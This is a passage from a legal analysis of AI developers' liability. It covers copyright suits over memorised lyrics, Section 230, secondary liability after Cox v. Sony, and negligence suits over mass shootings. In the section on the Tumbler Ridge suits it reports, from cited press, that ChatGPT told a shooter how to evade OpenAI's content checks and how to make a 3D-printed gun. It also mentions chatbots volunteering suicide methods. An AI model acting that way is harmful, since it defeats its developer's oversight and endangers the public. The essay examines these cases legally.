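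The same judge has ruled in a second suit by the same publishers, over more than 20,000 songs. Anthropic had asked her to dismiss the output claim in that suit permanently because the complaint contained no example of an infringing answer, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked her to dismiss a claim that he had personally copied lyrics. After the motions came up for argument in November, she dismissed claims against both but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, as Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports. A missing example is a defect in the complaint, so we can probably learn little from this ruling about whether users or Anthropic make the outputs.

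Lee's interest in categories suggests that she may answer differently for different outputs. She could decide that the user made the copy if they asked for all the words of a named song, but that Anthropic made it if the user asked for something original. In an injury case, a family's lawyer could use that division to argue that a chatbot that volunteered a method of suicide did something its user never asked for, while the developer would point to whatever the user did ask.

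### Munich and London

The Munich court in GEMA v. OpenAI made a similar division in November 2025 and ruled against the developer. OpenAI had argued that its models contain no particular texts, only what they learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users make the outputs and should be held responsible for them, because outputs appear only in response to prompts (PwC sets out both arguments in German).

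The judges disagreed. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* summarises their reasons: OpenAI ran the models, chose the lyrics as training data, and was responsible for the models' architecture and what they had memorised. The prompts were simple, and the models determined the content of the answers. The law firm CMS notes that the court held OpenAI responsible as both developer and provider.

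The court used the German concept of *Tatherrschaft*, roughly control over the act. It accepted that control can pass to a user who provokes an output, but not to one who just asks for a song's lyrics. The ruling goes further than the likely compromise in California because the developer remains responsible even when a user directly requests the lyrics. To take on that responsibility, a user would have to do something more elaborate, such as pasting in most of a lyric and pressing the model to finish it.

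OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The EU's Court of Justice may also affect the outcome. When the Munich judges ruled, that court was considering a Hungarian case, Like Company v Google. The Hungarian court had asked, among other things, whether the company behind a chatbot reproduces a press article if the user's prompt refers to that article. An answer would bind courts across the EU on copyright, but not on negligence.

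In Getty v Stability AI, also from November 2025, the English High Court decided a narrower copyright question. Getty had dropped its claims over outputs, and also those over training because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making its image model available there. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, like a file in the cloud, but held that a model which had never contained a copy of Getty's pictures couldn't be one. The following month she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

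Getty won part of its trade mark claim because early versions of the model sometimes put Getty's watermark on new pictures. Stability blamed users for the watermarks, but Smith held that Stability was responsible, mainly because it had controlled the training and users hadn't. So although the English ruling is better for developers on copyright, it is close to the Munich ruling on who makes an output. Trade mark law has its own tests, but users have as little control over an unrequested watermark as over an unrequested lyric.

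### When a model memorises a song

The German and English courts disagreed on whether a model contains copies partly because the two models had memorised different amounts. A language model generates text one piece at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next piece. Training raises the probability of whatever came next in the training text. A single document usually has little effect, but a famous lyric may appear on thousands of websites, and the model may then give each word a probability close to 100% when it follows the words before it.

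Small differences in that certainty matter a great deal over a long passage. If the model gives each correct next word a probability *p*, the chance that it produces *n* words in a row correctly is *p*ⁿ. Take a passage of 50 words:

- at 99 per cent per word, it comes out whole about 61 times in 100;
- at 90 per cent, about once in 200;
- at 30 per cent, practically never.

The probability of the most likely next word varies from word to word, and developers can make a model choose that word every time, which makes copying more reliable. Memorisation is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the prompt as well as the model. A long quotation in the prompt may make the next line nearly certain where a vague request wouldn't.

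American copyright law defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed and from which someone can reproduce it, with the help of a machine if necessary. Those who consider the model a copy argue that a model that reliably produces a lyric fits this definition, even if nobody can read the lyric in the model itself, because nobody can read a song in a compressed audio file either. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court took a similar view, though it accepted that the text-mining exception covers the earlier copies made while preparing training data. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, 2024) argues that if a user can extract a work from a model, the model must contain it.

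Developers reply that no part of the model is the song, since the same numbers help produce millions of other sentences and the lyric appears only if somebody writes a suitable prompt. This argument is decent when a passage comes out once in 200 attempts but poor when it comes out most of the time, and courts haven't chosen a threshold. The English case was easier because Getty didn't contend that the finished model stored its pictures. Getty argued that a model counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have involved unlawful copying. Smith could reject that argument and still, on different evidence, agree with the Munich judges about song lyrics.

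Memorisation also affects who makes the output. If the model already contains the lyric, the user only retrieves it, and the developer looks more like a video-on-demand service than a copy shop. Dangerous advice is rarely retrieved this way. A chatbot that helps someone plan an attack usually combines general facts with details from the conversation to produce a plan that did not exist before the user asked. A developer could fairly argue that this user contributed more to the output than a user who retrieves a lyric. But this argument can hurt the developer under Section 230, because a new plan is difficult to describe as information from someone else.

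### Someone else's information

A service loses Section 230 immunity for information it developed even "in part", so a chatbot's developer has to attribute the answer to someone else to claim immunity. That could be the user who typed the prompt or the people who wrote the training text.

The usual test for what counts as development comes from a 2008 Ninth Circuit decision about Roommates.com, a site that matched people looking for shared housing. The site required users to state their sex and sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. It also had an open box for further comments. The court held that a service loses immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had done so with its compulsory questions and its filtering, but not with the open box, where users wrote what they liked.

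Roommates.com lost its immunity but was not held liable, because the same court decided four years later that housing discrimination law doesn't apply to a person's choice of roommate.

The material contribution test is harder to apply to advice than to a questionnaire. A user might tell a chatbot about a plan to attack a crowd and ask when a building is busiest. If the chatbot repeats opening hours from the building's website, the violent purpose comes from the user and the facts come from the website, so the developer can argue that it added nothing unlawful. If the chatbot recommends an hour because the attack would hurt more people then, it has contributed to the harm. The same conversation might contain both kinds of answer, so a judge may not be able to decide immunity from the complaint alone.

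Jess Miers made the best-known case for immunity in a 2023 Techdirt article, when she was a lawyer at Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. She argued that chatbots, like search engines and autocomplete, respond to a user's prompt and use other people's text to predict what the user wants. She also worried that developers without protection would restrict lawful speech and that small companies couldn't afford the lawsuits. The same concerns persuaded the court in Zeran.

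A 2016 appeals court decision about Google gives AI developers some support. A Google search result had joined Colin O'Kroley's name to a phrase about indecency with a child, which came from a different case on the same page. Google's software created the false impression by cutting out text and placing an ellipsis between the pieces. The court still held that Section 230 protected Google, because another site had supplied all the words. The decision helps the developer of a chatbot that quotes web pages. It helps much less when a chatbot writes a consoling message to a suicidal teenager, since nobody else wrote that message.

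*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), by Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley, argues against blanket immunity. The paper examines the harmful outputs that developers test for, such as false accusations and instructions for weapons, and considers what liability might follow for defamation, speech that forms part of a crime, and wrongful death. It concludes that immunity depends on technical details, and that a system that quotes a retrieved passage has a better claim to it than one that generates an answer. It also warns that courts should consider what designs their rulings would encourage. A developer seeking immunity might build a chatbot to quote more and write less, which could make it safer in some cases but lead it to pass on dangerous documents in others.

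Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has written extensively in favour of free speech, reached a similar conclusion about libel in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). He argued that when a chatbot invents a quotation accusing a real person of a crime, the developer's own software has composed the accusation. The sponsors of Section 230, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, have also said they don't think it covers generative AI. A judge would give more weight to the statute's words than to what its sponsors said decades later, but the critics seem to have the better argument on the ordinary meaning of "in part".

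At the hearing in Gonzalez v. Google, a suit over YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI generates poetry and polemics, content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content." He assumed that Section 230 wouldn't protect it. He was using AI as an example to test a lawyer's argument, and the Court later disposed of the case without interpreting Section 230, so the remark is only a hint of one justice's view.

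Anderson v. TikTok carries more weight because the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided it. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after copying a "blackout challenge" video that TikTok had recommended to her. Other people made the video, so TikTok claimed immunity under Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for other people's speech. The Supreme Court had just said in Moody v. NetChoice that a platform's selection and arrangement of posts can be the platform's own expression, which the First Amendment protects. The Third Circuit reasoned that if a recommendation is TikTok's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also TikTok's own speech under Section 230, so the statute does not protect it.

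If choosing someone else's video is the platform's speech, a new paragraph written by a chatbot would seem even more clearly to be its developer's speech. But the Anderson court said the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it, and a chatbot's user always asks for something. The court's reasoning is also open to challenge. A newspaper exercises its own free speech rights when it selects readers' letters, but the letters are still other people's words, and Congress wrote Section 230 to protect that kind of publishing. In 2025, the Fourth Circuit continued to protect recommendations in a case against Meta over a racist murderer's radicalisation. A judge who thinks Anderson was wrong could still deny a chatbot immunity, because the chatbot writes the text itself.

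So far, developers haven't relied heavily on Section 230. When Character.AI asked a Florida judge to dismiss a mother's suit over her son's death, it instead invoked its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. This let the company avoid calling the chatbot's words its own. OpenAI did list Section 230 among its defences when it answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025.

### New in one court and borrowed in another

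Like Suno, Anthropic has defended its copying by saying that its system makes something new. Its lawyer, Sonal Mehta, said at the October hearing that training on lyrics leads to new content, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Families' lawyers would like to hold a company to such statements if it later calls a harmful answer someone else's information.

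Judicial estoppel could do this, because it stops a party from winning with one story in one case and the opposite story in another. In New Hampshire v. Maine (2001), the Supreme Court set out the main considerations: whether the later position is clearly inconsistent with the earlier one, whether a court accepted the earlier one, and whether the party would gain an unfair advantage. California's courts are stricter on consistency, requiring the two positions to be "totally inconsistent", and they also require that the party took both positions in a court or a similar tribunal. California's version would apply to most of the claims in the San Francisco group of cases against OpenAI.

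On the facts as they stand, estoppel would not stop OpenAI from raising a Section 230 defence, which protects online services from liability for content that others provide. In the Manhattan copyright case, OpenAI argues that its models learn from works rather than reproduce them, but Judge Stein has not yet accepted or rejected this. It told the Munich court that users make the outputs, but it lost there, and that position would be consistent with a Section 230 defence anyway. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee in 2023 that he didn't think Section 230 was the right framework for AI. That is the most awkward statement for OpenAI, but estoppel doesn't apply to it because a Senate hearing isn't a court. Suno's statements about its music generator can't bind OpenAI either.

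Anthropic is more exposed because it persuaded Judge Alsup that it trained Claude to produce new text, and he relied on this when he found fair use. The parties later settled, and courts disagree about how much a ruling counts after a settlement. A family suing Anthropic could still point out that he accepted the argument.

Even then, the family would have trouble showing that the developer had contradicted itself. Copyright protects the way an author expresses facts, not the facts themselves, so if a chatbot explains in new words how a common poison works, its developer can consistently call the wording new and the information old. OpenAI made this kind of argument in the Florida case when it said that ChatGPT provided publicly available information. A developer could also say that it was describing the purpose of training in general, not the origin of a particular answer.

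These distinctions protect the developer from estoppel, but they may not persuade a judge deciding an open question of law. The distinction between wording and information works for facts about poison but works badly for encouragement. When a chatbot tells a lonely user that his family doesn't understand him, the harmful part is the message itself, and no website supplied it. The statute also removes immunity from anyone who develops information in part, and a company that has spent years describing its system as creative will struggle to say that it contributed nothing. A lawyer can quote the copyright brief against that claim without relying on estoppel.

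The other side has some of the same tension. The music publishers say that Claude copies their lyrics and also that it floods the market with "new" ones, a word they put in quotation marks. But families aren't bound by what music publishers say. Industry groups also have more freedom than their members. Chamber of Progress has offered a brief for Anthropic in the lyrics case, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*, and it could still support immunity for chatbots in an injury case.

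### Two requests and three tests

Suppose one user asks a chatbot for the full lyrics of a famous song, and another asks for help with an attack. The developer plays much the same role in both cases, having trained the model, run the service and returned an answer automatically. Judges could still treat the developer as the responsible actor in one case and the user in the other.

| | Words of a song | Help with an attack |
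|---|---|---|
| Copyright volition | The user if the judge follows Cablevision; the developer if the judge accepts the publishers' argument or follows Munich | No copyright claim, unless the answer copies a protected text |
| Section 230 | No immunity, because Congress excluded copyright; otherwise the songwriter would be the likely source | Probably the developer, at least in part, if the model composed the advice; someone else if it only quoted a web page |
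| Tort causation | No ordinary injury claim | The attacker, and possibly the developer as well |

The first two tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same output. With the memorised lyric, the developer most resembles a copier under copyright law, but the information also most obviously came from another person. The reverse is true of the attack plan. Although the two conclusions sound alike, a copyright judge's conclusion that a developer made an output therefore doesn't by itself establish that the developer developed the information.

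Tort law allows a judge to hold more than one actor liable because an injury can have several legal causes, so the attacker's guilt doesn't by itself clear the developer. OpenAI's point about publicly available information is a serious answer if the chatbot only supplied facts the attacker could easily have found elsewhere, but a weaker one if the chatbot improved the plan or strengthened the attacker's resolve.

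The developer would then argue that a deliberate crime breaks the connection between its conduct and the deaths. Courts often accept this argument, but not when the defendant was careless because it failed to guard against that kind of crime. For example, a landlord who leaves the locks broken in a building with many burglaries can't always escape liability by blaming the burglar. Similarly, if a family proves that the developer should have guarded against requests for help with violence, blaming the violent person who made such a request would be a weak defense.

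A victory for the publishers in Concord would help people injured by AI outputs more than a victory for Anthropic would hurt them. If Judge Lee finds that Anthropic made even the copies of works that users requested by name, injured people can argue that the developer is closely enough connected to the output to satisfy a proximate cause test. If she finds that users made those copies, injured people can argue that copyright judges were looking for the one person who made a copy, while under both Section 230 and tort law it is enough for the developer to have played a part.

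## Is knowing about misuse enough for liability?

Even if a court finds that the user made an output, the company may still be liable for helping. A company that sells a tool to the public nearly always knows that some customers will misuse it, and occasionally it knows which ones. Judges in copyright cases have disagreed for more than a century about how much this knowledge matters, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court gave its strictest answer so far, in Cox v. Sony. Victims of two shootings are now suing OpenAI, alleging that it knew, or should have known, what the shooters were planning.

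### From *Ben-Hur* to file sharing

Ochoa, in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, starts with a 1911 case about an unlicensed film of the novel *Ben-Hur*. The Kalem company sold copies of the film to dealers and advertised them for public showing. The Supreme Court held Kalem liable for the showings, even though it didn't show the film to the public itself. The Court contrasted Kalem with a liquor seller who merely knows or suspects that a buyer will break the law, which "is not enough" for liability. In 1971 a federal appeals court in New York said that a party is liable for someone else's infringement if it knows about the infringement and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it. Lower courts used this test for the next fifty years.

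Universal and Disney sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder. Sony knew that some buyers would use it to infringe, but after a sale it couldn't tell which ones. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It borrowed a patent-law rule that protects the seller of an ordinary article of commerce even if some buyers use it to infringe. Under the Court's version, a copying device gets the same protection if it is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Court found two such uses for the Betamax. People could record programmes whose owners didn't mind, such as the children's presenter Fred Rogers, who testified in favour of home recording. They could also record other programmes to watch later, which the Court considered fair use. A general-purpose chatbot would pass this test easily, because a product only has to be capable of such uses, even if most people use it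 for something else.

Napster, the music-sharing service, was more involved with its users than Sony was. The songs stayed on users' computers, but Napster ran the central index that people searched. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit held that Napster could be liable if it knew about specific infringing files on its system and failed to act. Napster couldn't comply with the resulting court order and shut down. In a 2007 case the same court wrote that the operator of a computer system is liable if it actually knows that specific infringing material is available, could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage, and continues to provide access anyway. Victims' families would like a similar rule to apply when a company knows about a user's plan for a shooting.

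Grokster and StreamCast tried to avoid Napster's liability by giving away file-sharing software that worked without a central index and that they couldn't control once it was installed. They could also point to lawful uses, as Sony had. In 2005 the Supreme Court still ruled against them, because a company that distributes a tool in order to promote infringement is liable for the infringement that follows. The Court relied on three kinds of evidence: the companies had tried to attract former Napster users, had not tried to filter out infringing files, and earned more from advertising as more people used the software. It added that neither the lack of filters alone nor "mere knowledge" of infringement would have been enough.

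### What the Court decided in Cox

Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Ochoa recounts that in 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record labels sent Cox more than 163,000 notices that particular connections were sharing pirated music. Cox had a thirteen-strike policy, which began with polite requests and could end with the loss of service. It cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement over the two years, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

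A jury awarded the labels $1 billion, just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The Fourth Circuit rejected the vicarious liability claim, which requires direct profit from the infringement, because Cox charged a flat fee. It therefore ordered a new trial on damages. But it upheld the contributory claim, because the jury had seen evidence that Cox knew about specific repeat infringers and kept them as customers to protect its revenue.

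All nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing either that the provider induced infringement through specific acts, as in Grokster, or that the service was "tailored to infringement", meaning that it has no substantial lawful use. Cox had done nothing to promote piracy, and its internet service has many lawful uses.

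Ochoa thinks that, read literally, the decision protects even a provider that knows about specific infringing files, unless it takes steps to promote infringement. The Court's next move supports this reading. A lower court had used the "simple measures" test to rule against another internet provider, Grande, and on 6 April the Court threw out that ruling and told the lower court to reconsider.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but complained that the majority had ruled out aiding and abetting "without any meaningful explanation". The Court had expressly left room for other fault-based liability in Grokster. She would have held a provider liable if it knew that its help was substantially certain to further someone's wrong. The American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Torts 2d and Torts 3d* (2026) describes her example of a person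 who gives someone a gun, knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. That person can be liable for aiding the shooting even without wanting it to happen.

Cox escaped liability even under this approach because a notice identified only an internet connection, and the infringer could have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. According to the law firm MSK's summary, she thought the labels had shown Cox to be "indifferent" at most.

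Sotomayor also objected that a provider could now serve a customer who announced a plan to pirate music without risking liability. Cotropia and Gibson (2026) concede this in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, but reply that the same is true of the power company and of a shop that sells cables. Their comparison works well for internet access but less well for a chatbot, because the power company supplies the same current to everyone, while a chatbot's answer depends on what the customer has said about the plan.

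### Two tort cases and a common ancestor

The Supreme Court had recently decided two cases about aiding violence. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, the owner of YouTube, under an American anti-terrorism statute. They said the companies knew the Islamic State group was using their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Court unanimously ruled against them. The relatives had not alleged that the attackers planned the killing on these platforms, and the companies had offered the group only what they offered everyone. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The "Just Like Everyone Else" Test* is named for the second point.

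Taamneh is more flexible than Cox, though. Under Taamneh, a court weighs what the company knew together with how much it helped, so detailed knowledge can make up for modest help and vice versa. The Court took this approach from an older case that held a burglar's partner, who had kept his accounts, liable for a murder the burglar committed during a burglary. According to the summary in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), that case also extended liability to other "reasonably foreseeable acts" connected with the wrong. If an AI company knowingly helped a user make an illegal gun, a victim's family could argue that a shooting was foreseeable, even if the company knew nothing about the target.

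In Smith & Wesson v. Mexico (2025), Mexico sued seven American gunmakers, alleging that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold guns to traffickers for drug cartels. The Court again ruled unanimously for the companies. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is not "an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that breaks the law (The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). The law firm Weil (2025) notes that the Court decided both this case and Taamneh on motions to dismiss, before the plaintiffs could demand internal documents. OpenAI's motions in the shooting cases are at the same early stage.

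*Copyright and the Restatement of Torts* (2025), a Marquette Law School blog post by the law professor Bruce Boyden, makes the best case that contributory infringement and aiding and abetting have the same origin. Under the 1939 Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, a person is liable for someone else's wrong if he knows it is a wrong and gives "substantial assistance or encouragement". The copyright formula of 1971 is very similar. The judges who wrote it didn't name a source, but they discussed an earlier opinion that referred to "common law concepts of tort liability". Boyden infers the link from this wording, and his inference is fairly convincing.

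Both Cox and the federal government relied heavily on *Taamneh* when they asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The record labels replied that *Taamneh* was about a different statute. Thomas had written *Taamneh*, but he based his argument in *Cox* mainly on the *Ben-Hur* case, the Betamax case, *Grokster* and patent law. Sotomayor applied *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*. The two justices who treated copyright and tort as closely related would have kept more liability than the other seven, who reasoned mostly within intellectual property law.

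A developer that wants to use Cox in an injury case faces a difficulty. Thomas adopted the narrow rule mainly because the Copyright Act doesn't mention liability for other people's infringement, and Congress usually says so when it wants such liability. That reason doesn't apply to state injury law, because judges created most of it without any statute.

Trademark law may provide an early test of how far beyond copyright courts will extend Cox. Ochoa notes that under the Supreme Court's 1982 standard, a manufacturer is liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. The Court has now rejected almost the same rule for copyright without mentioning the trademark case. If lower courts won't extend Cox to trademarks, they are unlikely to extend it to claims over shootings.

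### The effect on AI copyright suits

Cox makes it harder to hold an AI company liable for its users' infringement. Arnold & Porter, in *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), largely agrees with Lyons about how far the ruling protects developers. Rub, in *The Cox Shock*, describes both remaining routes to liability as exceptionally difficult to prove.

In April 2025, Judge Stein in Manhattan let the New York Times pursue a contributory claim against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to a student note by Anderson, written under the old law, Stein relied on the companies' continuing relationship with their users and on the possibility that the companies knew, or should have known, about infringement. The law has since changed, and neither of those grounds would now prove intent.

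In Concord v. Anthropic, the music publishers dropped their contributory and vicarious infringement claims, which concerned users, within weeks of the Cox decision. Cox was probably part of the reason, but it can't be the only one, because it didn't change vicarious liability and Judge Lee had already dismissed an earlier version of these claims. Midjourney, an image generator, has moved to narrow film studios' suit against it, but there seems to be no ruling yet.

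Writers suing NVIDIA may have a way around Cox. They allege that NVIDIA gave customers scripts designed specifically to download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books, Frankfurt Kurnit reports. NVIDIA says its software is a general-purpose platform, comparable to Cox's internet service. The result may depend on whether a court considers the whole platform, which has many lawful uses, or only the scripts. An injury lawyer could similarly focus on one feature of a chatbot, such as a mode that plays violent characters, rather than the whole chatbot.

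After Cox, copyright owners have more reason to accuse AI companies of doing the copying themselves. Similarly, injured people can accuse the companies of being careless themselves, and many already do.

### The suits over two shootings

OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the widow's suit over the Florida State University shooting. It argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The two sides also disagree about the First Amendment, and the court doesn't appear to have ruled. The widow's claims include "negligent entrustment" (Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*), which traditionally covers someone who lends a car or a gun to a person obviously unfit to have it. The state of Florida, in a separate suit, accuses OpenAI of aiding and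 abetting.

OpenAI knew more about the other shooter, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026 and injured dozens more before taking her own life. OpenAI had flagged and banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese report on the court filings. OpenAI considered telling the police but didn't, as Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) reports. After the attack, OpenAI found she had a second account (Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026)).

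In April, seven suits followed in San Francisco federal court, alleging negligence and a defective product, according to Michigan Public (2026). By September there were 37 claims (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that victims and their relatives also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter.

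OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). It denies having the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. It also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those numbers show that the safeguards often worked, but a single useful answer could matter more than many refusals. IT之家 mentions a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to evade OpenAI's content checks and how to make a 3D-printed gun.

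The aiding and abetting claims look weaker than the negligence claims. Taamneh is a better precedent for OpenAI than Cox because it concerned alleged help to a killer. OpenAI can also argue that it banned the account it knew about, which is the opposite of help. The plaintiffs would probably have to show that OpenAI knew the attacker had returned after the ban, or that its help before the ban contributed to the attack. California's courts already require actual knowledge of the specific wrong, so Cox wouldn't add much. It would be more useful to a developer in a state where courts haven't settled what aiding and abetting requires.

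OpenAI also argues that the Tumbler Ridge cases belong in British Columbia, according to *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026). If it wins on this point, a Canadian judge could consider the reasoning in Cox and Taamneh but would not have to follow either.

### Why negligence doesn't need intent

In a negligence case, a company is liable if a reasonably careful company would have foreseen the danger and done more about it, even if the defendant neither wanted the harm nor knew it would happen. The court in Cox didn't address this standard because the labels argued that the company shared responsibility for its subscribers' infringement, not that it was careless. Boyden draws the same distinction within injury law, where the Restatement covers negligently enabling someone else's wrong and knowingly assisting it in separate sections.

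Duty is the difficult part. American courts generally don't require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, with some exceptions. In Tarasoff (1976), a student told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. Nobody warned her, and he later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns of such a danger must take reasonable care to protect the person at risk, because therapists have a special relationship with their patients.

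OpenAI says it isn't like a therapist, and in some ways it clearly isn't. It has no professional training in judging threats and has hundreds of millions of users. But the first suit over Tumbler Ridge, filed in Canada, alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of "mental health counsellor and pseudo-therapist", according to meadowlakeNOW. If the conversations support that allegation, the plaintiffs have a reasonable argument.

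The other exception applies to someone who helped create the danger. In a 1975 California case, a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another driver off the road, killing him. The station was liable for its own carelessness, even though the teenagers did the driving and it hadn't intended anyone to speed. A family could argue that a chatbot that strengthens a user's violent ideas also adds to the danger, while a developer would answer that it never broadcast an invitation to act recklessly.

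Developers have a good California case of their own. In 2018 an appeals court dismissed a suit against Apple by a family whose five-year-old daughter died when a driver using FaceTime hit their car. Apple had patented a way to lock the app while someone was driving but hadn't installed it. The court held that Apple owed the family no duty and that the connection between the phone's design and the crash was too remote. But Apple knew only that some drivers would misuse their phones, and had no warning about this driver.

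### Secondary liability under another name?

OpenAI's best reply is that negligence claims like these are secondary liability claims under another name. A plaintiff who can't prove that a company knowingly helped a killer can describe the same conduct as a careless failure to stop him, and ask for the same damages. If courts always accept this, the limits in Taamneh become pointless, because plaintiffs would have no reason to prove knowledge when carelessness was enough. The Court in Taamneh worried about holding communication companies liable for any wrongdoer they failed to stop. Colin Doyle, a law professor quoted in LMU's *Why the families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims may face difficult issues*, says that the legal system "generally" disfavours making a company responsible for other people's independent actions.

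I think this reply is strongest when a plaintiff's only complaint is that the company kept serving someone. A bank, a phone company and a chatbot developer could all face such a claim after almost any crime. The reply is weaker when the complaint concerns the company's own product or a danger it had identified. The law has long recognized that a person can be negligent about what someone else might do, as the radio station was. Negligence already requires a duty, which keeps companies from being liable for every customer's crime, so judges don't need to import an intent requirement.

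Smith & Wesson gives plaintiffs some support, even though Mexico lost. Mexico had to prove that the gunmakers aided and abetted crimes because a 2005 federal statute blocks most ordinary suits over the criminal use of guns. Congress passed it after cities sued gunmakers for negligence and public nuisance. If the rules on aiding and abetting had already defeated those suits, the gun industry would have needed the statute much less. AI developers have no comparable protection. In Taamneh, the Court said that the plaintiffs had identified no duty to cut off customers who misuse a service, but it left open whether such a duty might exist in other situations.

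### A flagged account that stays open

Suppose a man spends a month asking a chatbot about attacking the warehouse that fired him. The company's software flags his conversations. An employee reads them, decides he almost certainly means it, and leaves the account open. The chatbot then tells him when the night shift changes. He attacks at that time and kills three people.

| Rule | What the families would have to show | Likely result |
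|---|---|---|
| Cox, if a judge applied it to violence | The company encouraged attacks, or its chatbot had no substantial lawful use | The company wins |
| Taamneh | The company knowingly gave this man significant help | Could go to a jury |
| Ordinary negligence | The company owed a duty, took too little care, and so caused the deaths | Probably goes to a jury if the judge finds a duty |

The employee's knowledge makes no difference under Cox, but it matters a great deal under Taamneh because the company knew about one man's plan and its chatbot then helped with it. The company could reply that the chatbot would have told anyone about the shift change. If the chatbot had given him only recipes after the employee's review, the Taamneh claim would probably fail. Sotomayor's reason for excusing Cox wouldn't help this company much, since it had a particular person's conversations and not just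 a shared internet connection.

Real warnings are usually less certain. Suppose instead that 1 in 200 users with this kind of flag goes on to attack someone. A 0.5 per cent chance is far below the knowledge that aiding and abetting requires, but it may still be enough for negligence. To use invented figures, suppose an attack causes $50 million of harm and a report to the police prevents half of the attacks. Each report costs $22,000, including $20,000 for the distress of innocent people whom the police visit. The expected harm avoided is 1/200 × 1/2 × $50 million, or $125,000, which exceeds the cost of a report, so not reporting would be careless under Judge Hand's formula. If only 1 in 10,000 flagged users were dangerous, a report would avoid just $2,500 of expected harm, and the company could reasonably decide not to report.

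The families would still have to prove causation. Closing the account might have achieved little, because the man could have opened another, as Van Rootselaar did. A report to the police might have stopped him, but the families would need evidence of how the police would have responded. The police might have searched his home and found a gun, or talked to him briefly and left.

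## Can a harmful output be treated as a design defect?

Suits over a user's crime depend heavily on what the company knew about that user. A plaintiff can avoid some of the dispute over that knowledge by suing over how the company built its service. The plaintiff then claims that the service was dangerous to people like the victim, regardless of who wrote the text it displayed. Lawyers developed this approach against social media companies, partly to get around Section 230, and are now using it against chatbot developers.

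### The speed filter

On 28 May 2017, three young men died in Wisconsin when their car ran off the road at about 113 miles an hour and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, a passenger had used Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. Snapchat gave users trophies and other rewards without explaining how to earn them, and many users suspected that there was one for reaching 100 miles an hour. Two of the families sued Snap for negligent design. They said the company should have known about the danger from news reports, an online petition and at least three earlier accidents.

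A trial judge dismissed the parents' suit against Snap under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit revived it in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). The court reasoned that a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product differs from any duty a publisher owes its readers. Snap could have met that duty without changing any user's posts. Snap had also created the filter and the rewards itself, so the claim didn't depend on information from someone else. But the court added that the parents couldn't have blamed Snap for showing the young men their friends' speeding videos.

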